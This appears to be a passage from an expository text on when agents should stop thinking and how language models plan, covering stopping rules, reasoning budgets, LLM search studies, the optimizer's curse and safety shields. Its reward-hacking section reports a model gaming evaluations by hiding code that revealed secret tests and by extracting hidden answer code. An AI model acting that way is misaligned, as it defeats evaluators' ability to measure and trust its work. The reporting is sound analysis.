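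She would do better to learn the first term and stop if it is −2, because B can then be worth at most 8. If the first term is +2, learning the second gains her 1 point on average. This plan takes 1.5 computations and gains 0.5 points on average, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for each computation is less than a third of a point.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule may stop computing too early but never continues when the optimal policy would stop. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Anna's case doesn't meet this condition, because the second term is worth more than the first.

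An agent using a *blinkered* rule considers any number of computations, but only about one action at a time. This rule solves Anna's problem, because both unknown terms concern B. It fails if she needs to learn about both actions. Suppose A is worth 9 or 11 and B is worth 7.5 or 9.5, with all four combinations equally likely. Learning about only one of them never changes her choice, but learning about both gains 0.125 on average, because a quarter of the time A is worth 9 and B is worth 9.5.

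Hay and colleagues tested these rules on choices among 25 actions with unknown chances of success. The blinkered rule had the lowest average loss, including a penalty for each simulation. Reducing that penalty soon stopped helping the one-step rule, because the rule quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

They also prove that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the gain from knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. In Anna's first example, that gain is 2, so if each computation costs 0.1, she should do at most 20 on average. She may need far more in a single case, because successes and failures can keep cancelling out, leaving the decision unresolved. An agent with a deadline therefore needs a separate time limit, even if its stopping rule is optimal.

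One Go program that used UCT stopped simulating once the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of games against the ordinary version. Some of this gain came from a better choice of which moves to simulate, and the threshold had to be found by trial and error.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

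An *anytime algorithm* can return an answer whenever it has to stop, and its answers are expected to improve with time. Iterative deepening is an anytime algorithm whose answers improve in large steps. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) points out that Monte Carlo tree search can stop after any simulation, while alpha-beta search can use only the parts it has completed.

A program can sometimes stop searching early without changing which move it plays. Suppose it has a budget of 1,000 simulations and plays the move with the most visits. After 700 simulations, its favourite has 450 visits and the runner-up has 120. The runner-up can reach at most 420, so the program can stop and save 300 simulations for a harder move. The full search would have chosen the same move, though that move might still be a bad one. "Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search" tested several ways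 to divide thinking time over a game and found its STOP strategy the most effective in all five games.

*Contract algorithms* must be given their running time in advance and may give no useful answer if stopped sooner. In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein et al. show how to run them in sequence so that the system can be stopped at any time. For example, a planner can run such an algorithm for 1 second, then start again with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds. If the deadline comes after 60 seconds, the 32-second run is unfinished, so the planner uses the answer from the 16-second run. Once the first run has finished, this schedule always provides an answer from a run at least a quarter as long as the time available.

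To decide how long to run an algorithm, a designer can measure its *performance profile*, the expected quality of its answer after each amount of time. *Deliberation scheduling* uses these profiles to divide thinking time among several decisions. Suppose a warehouse robot has to respond to one event in 4 minutes and to another in 6. Each minute of thought adds this much to the value of its response:

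| | First minute | Second minute | Third minute | Fourth minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Second event | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean's method works backwards from the last event. The robot can use the final two minutes only for the second event, which gains 9 + 6 = 15. The method then assigns each of the first four minutes to whichever decision gains more from it, which adds 8, 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 35. If the robot thought only about the first event until it happened, the total would be 31.

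Schut and Wooldridge report that Boddy and Dean proved this schedule optimal when the agent knows the time of each event, the value of one response doesn't depend on the others, and each extra minute gains no more than the one before. A route planner that produces nothing useful for two minutes and then a plan worth 20 violates the last condition, and the method may never give it the first minute. The one-step rule fails for the same reason. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of controlling a system made of several anytime algorithms. For example, a robot that plans its route from a map it is still improving can't schedule mapping and route planning as if they were independent.

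A performance profile is an average over earlier problems. If the current problem is unusually hard, an agent following a fixed schedule will stop thinking too soon, so the agent should check its actual progress and revise the schedule.

### The cost of deciding whether to think

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent could ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people do stop at some point, and asks what makes it rational to stop there. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, reviews two existing responses. One relaxes the standards of rationality, and the other judges behaviour indirectly, by the reasoning behind it.

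Economists face a related objection that it seems inconsistent to assume an agent finds the best way to decide if it can't find the best action. Choosing how to decide is also a decision, so the problem repeats at each level. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, follows this regress to its limit and models how the agent perceives all its options, including every way to refine its perceptions. The agent must choose the option it perceives as best, so the assumption is consistent. But the model doesn't give designers a method for computing that choice.

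In practice, the agent has to limit the time it spends on these checks. Suppose a simulation takes 1 millisecond and estimating the value of another takes 4 milliseconds. A program that checks before every simulation runs 200 simulations per second. If it checks once every hundred simulations, it runs about 960 per second, and at most 99 more than it should before stopping. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect control of reasoning will often do worse than none, because an uncontrolled agent reaches the same answer with less computation. A moderate amount of control can do better than either perfect control or none.

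Designers usually end the regress of thinking about how long to think before the agent starts. They may set a fixed rule, such as ten seconds per move, which is easy to check but wastes time on easy decisions and cuts hard ones short. Or they may train a *stopping policy*, a learned rule for when to stop thinking. Most of the computation then happens during training, so the agent can apply the policy quickly. Either way, the designer is choosing a program, as bounded optimality requires. A learned policy can adapt to each problem, but good results in training don't guarantee that it will stop at the right time on new problems.

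### Reasoning budgets in language models

The largest recent tests of learned stopping involve *reasoning models*, language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers measure the length of this reasoning in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A stopping rule checks the reasoning at intervals. If the reasoning seems sufficient, the rule inserts a marker that ends it and makes the model answer.

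*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes three main kinds of evidence that stopping rules use. Some rules read the model's internal activity. Others ask the model for provisional answers and stop when these agree. A third group measures the model's confidence or briefly asks it whether it has reasoned enough. To build a rule of the first kind, researchers can find an early point in each recorded chain of reasoning from which the model already answers correctly, then train a small classifier to recognise such points.

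But a classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't estimate whether more reasoning would help. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right on each of two problems, and another 1,000 tokens would raise this to 90% on the first but leave the second unchanged. A rule that stops at 80% confidence would continue on both. *OS-Pruner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that continues only when the expected improvement in the answer exceeds the cost of the extra tokens. This is the value-of-computation criterion, extended to include later steps.

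Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping methods on five open models and eight sets of problems. The table gives the accuracy of three methods on mathematics and science:

| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 46.9% | 29.7% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| DEER (confidence in short trial answers) | 77.3% | 68.6% | 71.5% |
| PUMA (provisional answers and earlier reasoning) | 79.9% | 65.1% | 72.0% |
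| TERMINATOR (trained predictor) | 45.0% | 57.2% | 28.6% |
| Best budget, chosen in hindsight | 89.4% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

The paper's efficiency scores imply that DEER used very roughly half as many tokens as full reasoning on gpt-oss-20b, but its accuracy was five percentage points lower. On Qwen3.5-4B, it lost almost twelve points. Another method, Statistical Early Exit, kept nearly all the accuracy but saved almost no tokens. TERMINATOR's poor results may be partly due to how the researchers retrained it. The tested models are fairly small, so the figures may not hold for the largest ones.

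The last row counts a question as solved if any tested budget produced a correct answer. This includes lucky guesses, so the row is not a realistic target. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of two random guesses is right 75% of the time.

The methods did worse outside mathematics and science. On questions that test for false claims, Qwen3.5-4B was right 46.5% of the time with DEER and 52.4% with no reasoning. Checking whether to stop can also use up the tokens saved by stopping early, especially on programming problems, where a single provisional answer may take hundreds of tokens. After a forced stop, Qwen3.5-4B often kept reasoning inside its answer, and it did so after nearly half of the earliest stops. This count is approximate because it relies partly on detecting words such as "wait" and "hmm".

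### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Most failed stops in the audit came too early, but a model can also lose a correct answer by reasoning for longer. Nguyen and colleagues looked at cases where one method had stopped at a correct answer and others stopped later in the same chain. The later answers were wrong between 0.8% and 20.6% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. Some of this is chance, because a model can give different answers from the same reasoning. When they sampled eight answers at each of many random points, the average drop beyond what chance explains was only about 1.2 percentage points. A method that searches for the right budget by repeated halving can still go wrong, because it is reliable only if more reasoning never hurts.

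Pushing a model to keep reasoning can greatly reduce its accuracy. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The extra reasoning would therefore have been harmful even with unlimited computation. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the decline began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones, so no single token limit suits both.

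The effect also depends on the model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on problems with distracting information. On one task, longer reasoning made all the Claude models less accurate, while OpenAI's o-series models stayed near perfect. On another, longer reasoning made the o-series models more accurate and Claude Opus 4 less accurate, but Claude Opus 4 still outperformed them.

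A route planner can avoid this kind of decline by keeping the best complete route it has found. A reasoning model usually can't score its own answers as reliably, so a worse answer may replace a better one. If a program can test the answers, it should save the best one that passes. Otherwise, the designer has to measure accuracy on similar problems at several computation limits before choosing one.

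### What to have ready when time runs out

A planner needs a valid default action before it starts to think, and that action must still be possible and safe at the deadline. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* notes that in many settings an agent can stay where it is while it searches. A warehouse robot can usually do this, but an aircraft can't, so its default might be to circle, which the planner would have to replace before the fuel ran too low to land. The planner should change the default only after it has finished checking a better action, and it should leave enough time to carry that action out.

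The planner should also warn its user when the possible error in its estimates is too large to tell which of the best two options is better. Suppose it estimates the value of A at 10 and B at 9.8. If each estimate is off by at most 0.1, A is at least as good as B and the planner doesn't need to warn the user. If each could be off by 5, A could be worse than B by as much as 9.8. If time remains, the planner should use it to compare the two options further. Otherwise it can take the default or pass the decision to a person or a slower program. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) includes a similar choice for language models, which can stop and hand a problem to a fallback if it looks unsolvable within the budget.

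A warning based on the program's own estimates will miss errors that those estimates don't reflect. For example, KataGo's estimates usually didn't reflect the threat from the cyclic attack until it had almost succeeded.

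## Planning with language models

A rule for when to stop reasoning doesn't show whether a language model's reasoning contains a plan, or whether its answer depends on that plan.

Designers combine language models with planning in three ways. In the counting game, a model could write out a few possible sequences of moves and then choose Anna's first move. A search program could instead try the possible first moves and call the model to suggest Boris's replies, predict the new total, or estimate how good that total is for Anna. Or the model could translate the rules into code once, and a program could then use backward induction to find Anna's first move.

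| Arrangement | Proposes moves | Predicts results | Compares results and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | Model | Model | Model |
| Search program that calls a model | Usually the model | Model or exact simulator | Search program |
| Model-written rules | Code | Code | Solver |

Backward induction is exact because it lists every move, predicts every result correctly and passes the values back correctly. A model that reasons in text can fail at any of these steps, so its choice is not guaranteed to be optimal. A search program or solver takes over some of the steps, and its guarantees depend on which steps the model still performs.

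### Lookahead that barely affects the move

Some researchers argue that language models can't plan, because producing text one token at a time doesn't support systematic search and backtracking. Others point to the models' strong results in mathematics, programming and games. Both sides have relied mainly on whether models succeed at tasks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead examined the models' reasoning traces in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*.

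In one study, 27 language models played four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board until one has four in a line. Every pair of models played four games. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, giving 9,696 reasoning traces. GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree of the moves the model had explicitly considered. A person also transcribed 140 of the traces into trees, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%.

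The average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, and individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead in this game, and further as they gain expertise. Models with larger trees won more often. Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, explained this advantage, and depth didn't predict wins once the researchers accounted for breadth. With only 14 models, they could have missed a small effect of depth.

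They then tested which part of each tree best explains the model's move. Suppose a model considers two moves and one reply to each:

| Move | Score right after the move | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while a *myopic* player, who scores only the position right after each first move, chooses A. The researchers fitted both rules to the models' choices, using a scoring formula that counts unfinished lines and pieces near the centre. The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where the two rules predicted different moves, the myopic rule correctly predicted the model's move 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times.

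A third rule gave deeper positions an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and the best weight was close to 0 for every model. With a more general scoring formula, the best weight was 0 for ten models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three, so deeper positions may have had some influence in those three models.

To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. They always removed the final decision, so that the model couldn't simply copy it:

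| What else they removed | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the largest rejected option | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that simulate only the first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

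The reasoning therefore affects the choice, but the paragraphs that look further ahead have almost no effect beyond that of the paragraphs about the first move. Alternatively, the model may have looked further ahead before writing a paragraph that says only that the first move "looks strong", in which case keeping that paragraph would preserve the result of the deeper search. The better fit of the myopic rule makes this explanation less likely.

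Lookahead that can't change the choice has no value by the test in the last section, but the user still pays for the tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that relying on shallow evaluation might be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable a few moves ahead.

The study covers a single game and compares depths that GPT-5 read from text with human depths that researchers inferred from moves. The proprietary models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the results don't show how those models plan. Even when a trace contains a long line of play, the model may not have relied on it.

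### Search programs that call a model

A search program can ensure that the results of looking further ahead affect the choice of move. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex, and chess with a shuffled starting position. The model can list the legal moves in a position, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and write out the position that follows a given move.

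In *external search*, an AlphaZero-style tree search calls a language model for every new position, so it doesn't need a separate chess program to supply the rules. This method reached grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. AlphaZero used about 10,000 simulations, and conventional engines use up to millions. These counts don't measure total computation, because a call to a language model takes far more computation than a step in a conventional engine.

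The search bases its prior on the model's estimates, but divides a small share of the prior equally among all legal moves. If that share is 3% and there are 30 moves, each move has a prior of at least 0.001. In the earlier example, a sacrifice with that prior had to wait at least about 1,000 visits. A legal move that the model fails to list is never tried.

If the model returns a badly formatted position, the program gives it a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it. This doesn't catch errors in correctly formatted positions, such as a knight on the wrong square. Discarding a position that follows a strong reply by the opponent can also do harm, because it removes that reply from the search.

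The effect of replacing one exact part with a model, while everything else stays exact, depends on the part:

| What the model supplies | What remains guaranteed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which to try moves | Alpha-beta still finds the exact value | The search takes longer |
| A selection of the agent's own moves | The agent can still secure the payoff it finds, if the search runs to the end of the game | It may miss a better plan |
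| A selection of the opponent's replies | No payoff | An omitted reply may refute the plan |
| Estimates at the depth limit | A bounded loss, if the largest error is known | The largest error is usually unknown |
| The next state | No payoff, unless the size of the errors is known | The search may plan for states that can't occur |

Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out the search itself, a method they call *internal search*. The model learned from minimax trees up to three plies deep and two to five moves wide, and Stockfish scored the chess positions. The prompt sets the depth and width, and the model produces both the tree and the move in a single call. Its play improved steadily as its search budget grew. In one chess position, the model preferred a losing or drawing move without search but found the only winning move when it searched.

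Unlike ordinary reasoning models, this model learned from examples in which values pass back up the tree. But no program checks its copying or comparisons, so minimax's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Its text also has to fit in its context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The researchers left out trees three plies deep and five moves wide, which have 125 endings, because their text was too long.

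### Choosing questions for the worst case

An agent may also have to plan which questions to ask. Suppose a car has one of three faults, and a mechanic can ask about only one at a time. If the mechanic always starts with the same fault, either of the others takes two questions to identify. If the mechanic instead picks the first fault to ask about at random, identifying any of the three takes ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2 ≈ 1.67 questions on average.

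*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) extends this idea to long lists by treating the hidden item as an opponent's choice. A language model proposes three questions and predicts which of the remaining items would get a "yes" to each. The program repeats this until it has looked three questions ahead. It estimates that n remaining items will need another log₂ n questions, solves this small game with CFR, and draws the next question from the resulting strategy.

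They compared the method with Uncertainty of Thought, which also looks ahead but assumes that every item is equally likely. The table shows the number of questions for the hardest item on each list, using GPT-4.1. The figures for Game of Thought are averages over ten runs per item:

| List | Items | Game of Thought | Uncertainty of Thought | Model asks without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common items | 136 | 10.2 | 11 | 13.8 |
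| Cat and dog breeds | 25 | 7.4 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Diseases | 100 | 12.2 | 13 | 16.8 |
| Car faults | 59 | 7.9 | 9 | 12.7 |

Seven questions would be enough to identify one of 100 diseases if each question halved the remaining list, but such questions are often hard to phrase naturally. Game of Thought's advantage grew when some items were more urgent than others. Its worst weighted cost was then 16% to 34% lower than that of Uncertainty of Thought, across two models and four lists.

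CFR's guarantee covers only the game built from the proposed questions and estimated endings. In one test, the researchers made a single breed 100 times as important as any other, so the best first question was whether the answer was that breed. The program asked this question when the researchers added it to the candidate questions, but did much worse when they didn't.

The method also assumes that every answer is correct. A single wrong answer permanently removes the right item from the list. If each answer were right 99% of the time, a twelve-question diagnosis would rule out the right disease about 11% of the time.

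The program spends most of its time waiting for the language model. Building the whole tree for 25 items took 5 to 6 hours, so the program builds only the next three levels at each turn. With the same settings, it makes about as many model calls as Uncertainty of Thought, so the better worst case takes little extra time.

### Prediction errors add up

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reviews *text world models*, which predict in text how an action will change a web page, a program or a conversation. Some agents use these models to predict only the immediate result of each of several actions, then take the action that looks best. Others run a tree search in which each prediction builds on the one before. Such a search can look further ahead than the model can predict reliably.

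Trained world models can predict single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured text games. But if a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, the errors are independent, and none of them corrects another, it gets all h steps right with probability pʰ:

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |

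The evidence in the survey suggests that language models predict less reliably when they look further ahead. WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict the next web page, performed worse as it looked further ahead. R-WoM bases its predictions on retrieved tutorials, but on a test of computer use they helped only up to about three steps ahead. Language models identified the right next state more than 75% of the time, but rarely scored above 65% when they had to predict a whole procedure.

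Searching over more actions also raises the chance that the model will wrongly predict success for at least one of them. Suppose ten actions would all fail, and the model wrongly predicts success for each with probability 5%. At least one will look successful 40% of the time. With thirty such actions, this rises to 79%. A program that picks the action with the best predicted result will tend to choose one of these failing actions.

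A world model with high average accuracy can also get a crucial detail wrong. For example, its prediction of a shop page may match the real page almost word for word but leave out the product that the agent needs to buy. One training method therefore rewards the model when its prediction would lead an agent to the same next action as the real page.

Search can still help when the predictions are good enough. In a block-stacking task, tree search with a 33-billion-parameter model did better than GPT-4 reasoning without search. An agent can also limit how much errors accumulate by using the world model only to check its next action. Li and colleagues report that these checks improved success on web tasks and prevented some catastrophic actions.

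### Rules that a solver can search

A language model can also write the rules of an environment as code, which then computes every later prediction. A 2025 system called Code World Models translates a game's written rules into Python and runs Monte Carlo tree search on the result. According to Li and colleagues, the system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in most of the games tested.

As with the wrong entry in Anna's payoff table, the solver's guarantee covers only the game that the code describes. Suppose a model codes the counting game but lets players add only 1 or 2, not 3. Backward induction on that code gives 1 as Anna's best opening, with a guaranteed 3 points. In the real game, opening with 1 guarantees her only 1 point, when she could have had 4.

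Anna can look for such errors by replaying recorded games in the code. However many games she replays, the mistake shows up only if somebody adds 3 in one of them, so the tests have to cover the rules that affect her choice. The code gives the same result every time for the same input, so she can reproduce an error and fix it.

This approach suits board games, software tools and databases because their rules can be written as a program. Code that predicts how a customer will respond to an offer is much harder to write. Each new environment also needs its own code and tests, although the agent can reuse them for every decision.

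### Letting a model overrule the solver

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to compute an equilibrium strategy in advance and lets a language model decide when to depart from it. The paper tests this system, also called SAGE, on small versions of poker, Liar's Dice and the card game Goofspiel. At each decision, the model receives the equilibrium probabilities and an estimate of the opponent's playing style. If similar situations have come up before, it also receives up to six suggestions about what it may have overlooked.

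The table shows average payoffs per game against six styles of opponent. Hypothetical Minds is another language-model agent, which reasons at length about its opponent:

| Method | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 1,800 to 3,300 |
| Equilibrium strategy alone | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 | none |
| Model shown the equilibrium | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 | 2,700 to 6,300 |
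| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 | 4,600 to 15,900 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.82 | 0.47 | 2.84 | 82,000 to 646,000 |

SAGE used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as the model alone, but far fewer than Hypothetical Minds. The tests favoured SAGE in one respect, because the opponents played the same six styles it is designed to recognise.

SAGE doesn't limit how far the model can depart from the equilibrium strategy, so it loses the equilibrium's protection. In one poker hand, the model bet where the equilibrium strategy would bet only 0.7% of the time. It bet because its estimate gave the highest probability, 17.6%, to a very cautious opponent. The bet won the hand, but an estimate so close to the 16.7% from a uniform guess over six possible styles hardly justified it.

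SAGE did less well against other agents. In Leduc poker, it came out ahead against five of ten opponents and lost an average of 2.97 chips per game to a model given only the equilibrium strategy. That match lasted 60 games, so luck may explain part of the loss. The equilibrium strategy was exploitable by at most about 0.01 chips per hand. Limiting how far SAGE departs from the equilibrium, as in safe exploitation, would protect it better against a wrong estimate.

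The advantage also depends heavily on how good the solver's strategy is. When Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the Leduc strategy with one exploitable by up to 0.5 chips, SAGE's average payoff fell from 1.14 to 0.83, close to the 0.78 of the model alone. SAGE may therefore help much less in larger games, where a good equilibrium is hard to compute.

### Games without instructions

SAGE and Game of Thought start with a known goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the agent has to discover the goal itself. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It has to explore, work out the rules, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win. Ten people tried each environment, and the foundation included it only if at least two of them completed every level.

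The score for a completed level is based on the number of actions:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human benchmark scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more. The agent gets a little extra credit for using fewer actions than the benchmark, but that credit can't make up for levels it fails to complete.

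When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. The models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%. All of them played without a *harness*, a program built around a model to guide it, for example with extra instructions or tools.

These scores depend on how many actions an agent takes and which levels it completes, not just on the share of levels completed. An agent that completed every level with 26% more actions than the human benchmark would score about 63%. An agent that matched the benchmark on the first four of five levels and failed the last would score 67%. If it matched the benchmark on only the first level and completed no others, it would score 6.7%, more than ten times the best score at release.

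Luck couldn't explain a high score, because the designers aimed for levels that random play solves no more than once in 10,000 tries. A low score is harder to interpret, because it could reflect poor planning, exploration or memory. For example, an agent may plan well but never discover what counts as winning. The score also doesn't show how many moves ahead a system looks, or whether it uses deep lookahead better than the models that Chen, Li and colleagues studied. The release scores cover only models available in March 2026.

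A harness can help greatly in one environment and not at all in another. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one environment without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using a few of the public environments. On another environment, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

The score counts only actions in the environment, so an agent that reasons for an hour before each move can score as well as one that answers immediately. The environment also waits while the agent thinks, and a mistake leads only to extra actions or a failed level. An agent with a deadline, or one whose first mistake could do serious harm, would need a different test.

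## Acting when the model or the goal may be wrong

An agent can search without error and still choose badly if its payoff estimates are noisy, its model leaves something out, or its goal isn't what the designer wanted. Searching more widely can worsen all three problems, as it does when an agent relies on a text world model.

### The best-looking action is usually overrated

Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by 1.54 on average. With a hundred actions, this average rises to 2.51. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name.

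A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that the effect doesn't require normal errors or equally good actions. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the best action's estimate, while its true value is no higher than the best action's. The agent therefore overrates its choice by at least as much as it overrates the best action, and the error in the best action's estimate averages 0. The effect is weaker when one action is clearly better. The agent overrates its choice by 0.56 on average when two actions are equally good, but by only 0.21 when one is better by 2.

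Overrating costs nothing when all the actions are equally good. It becomes costly when an agent compares an option it knows well with others it knows poorly. Suppose a familiar plan is worth exactly 1, while every untried plan is worth 0 and the agent's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 1:

| Untried plans examined | Average estimate of the best-looking one | Chance that the agent drops the familiar plan |
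|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | almost 100% |

The agent can correct for this by *shrinking* each estimate towards the value that such plans usually have. Suppose similar plans have had true values averaging m, with a standard deviation of s, and the agent's estimate x has an error with a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

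m + w(x − m), where w = s² / (s² + σ²).

If untried plans have averaged 0 with s = 0.5, then w = 0.2. An estimate of 2.51 shrinks to 0.50, so the agent keeps the familiar plan. An untried plan would need an estimate above 5 to replace it.

Smith and Winkler show that an agent choosing by adjusted estimates won't be disappointed on average if its assumptions about m, s and σ are right. Ben-Haim objects that it's unclear where the agent would get these probabilities. If the agent in the example wrongly assumes s = 2, it shrinks 2.51 only to 2.01 and switches to the worse plan. Shrinking works best when there is a long record of similar choices. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies shrinking to companies' experiments on their products, where the versions that did best in testing also tend to be overrated.

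### A precise measure of the wrong thing

Shrinking corrects random errors in an estimate, but it can't help if the agent is estimating the wrong thing. Suppose a warehouse wants a robot to load 50 boxes, and scores it by how often a box passes the scanner at the loading door. The robot could carry one box past the scanner 50 times. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly in a way the designer wouldn't want. The robot's estimate of the score is exactly right, so σ = 0, w = 1, and shrinking changes nothing.

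A wider search is more likely to find such a plan. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this for *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. Suppose 1% of answers are worthless but trick the program into giving them the top score. The program rates all other answers correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1:

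| Answers sampled | Chance of picking a trick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.05 |

Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. They call reward hacking inevitable, although their theorem also allows quality to keep rising. Their program, HedgeTune, looks for the value of n where quality peaks, using a set of answers whose true quality is known. In this example, a random set of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no tricks, in which case HedgeTune would recommend sampling too many answers.

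Researchers differ on how dangerous a slightly wrong goal is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a stand-in for the true goal will cause a catastrophe unless its designers specify the stand-in in astronomical detail. In the same model, a roughly specified goal can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that in one common form of training, scoring errors are harmless if they affect only answers the language model is unlikely to produce. The table is consistent with both findings. A trick that makes up 1% of answers hardly matters when the model writes one answer, but it is usually chosen when the model writes 300.

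A recent test shows how much can depend on what counts as success. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

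| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and it believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. METR could recalculate the result because it had detected the cheating, but nothing corrects an agent that chooses its actions by a faulty score unless its designer adds a separate protection.

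### Actions that can't be undone

A chess program can try a sacrifice in its search, find that it loses, and return to the original position, but an agent that deletes a customer's only database can't undo the deletion. If each untested action has a 1% chance of doing permanent damage, an agent that tries a hundred of them has a 63% chance of doing such damage at least once. Testing the actions in a simulator first helps only if the simulator reproduces the damage they would do.

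Two actions can be harmless separately but irreversible together, so checking each action in isolation isn't enough. For example, deleting either a file or its only backup still leaves a copy, but deleting both loses the data permanently. A *shield* deals with this by allowing an action only if the agent can continue safely after every possible outcome.

To build a shield, a designer lists all the states that aren't disasters. A program then removes every state in which each available action could lead to a disaster or a removed state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent among the remaining states, and the shield allows only such actions.

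Suppose a drone can recharge only at its base. Flying one kilometre takes 1 unit of charge in calm air and 2 in a headwind, and the wind can change at any time. The drone needs 2 units per kilometre to be sure of getting home, so the shield applies these limits:

| Distance from base | Charge needed to be sure of returning | Charge needed to fly another kilometre out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0 | 4 |
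| 1 km | 2 | 6 |
| 2 km | 4 | 8 |
| 3 km | 6 | 10 |

A drone that starts with 10 units will always return. But in calm air the shield turns it back after 3 km, although it could have flown 5 km out and still returned.

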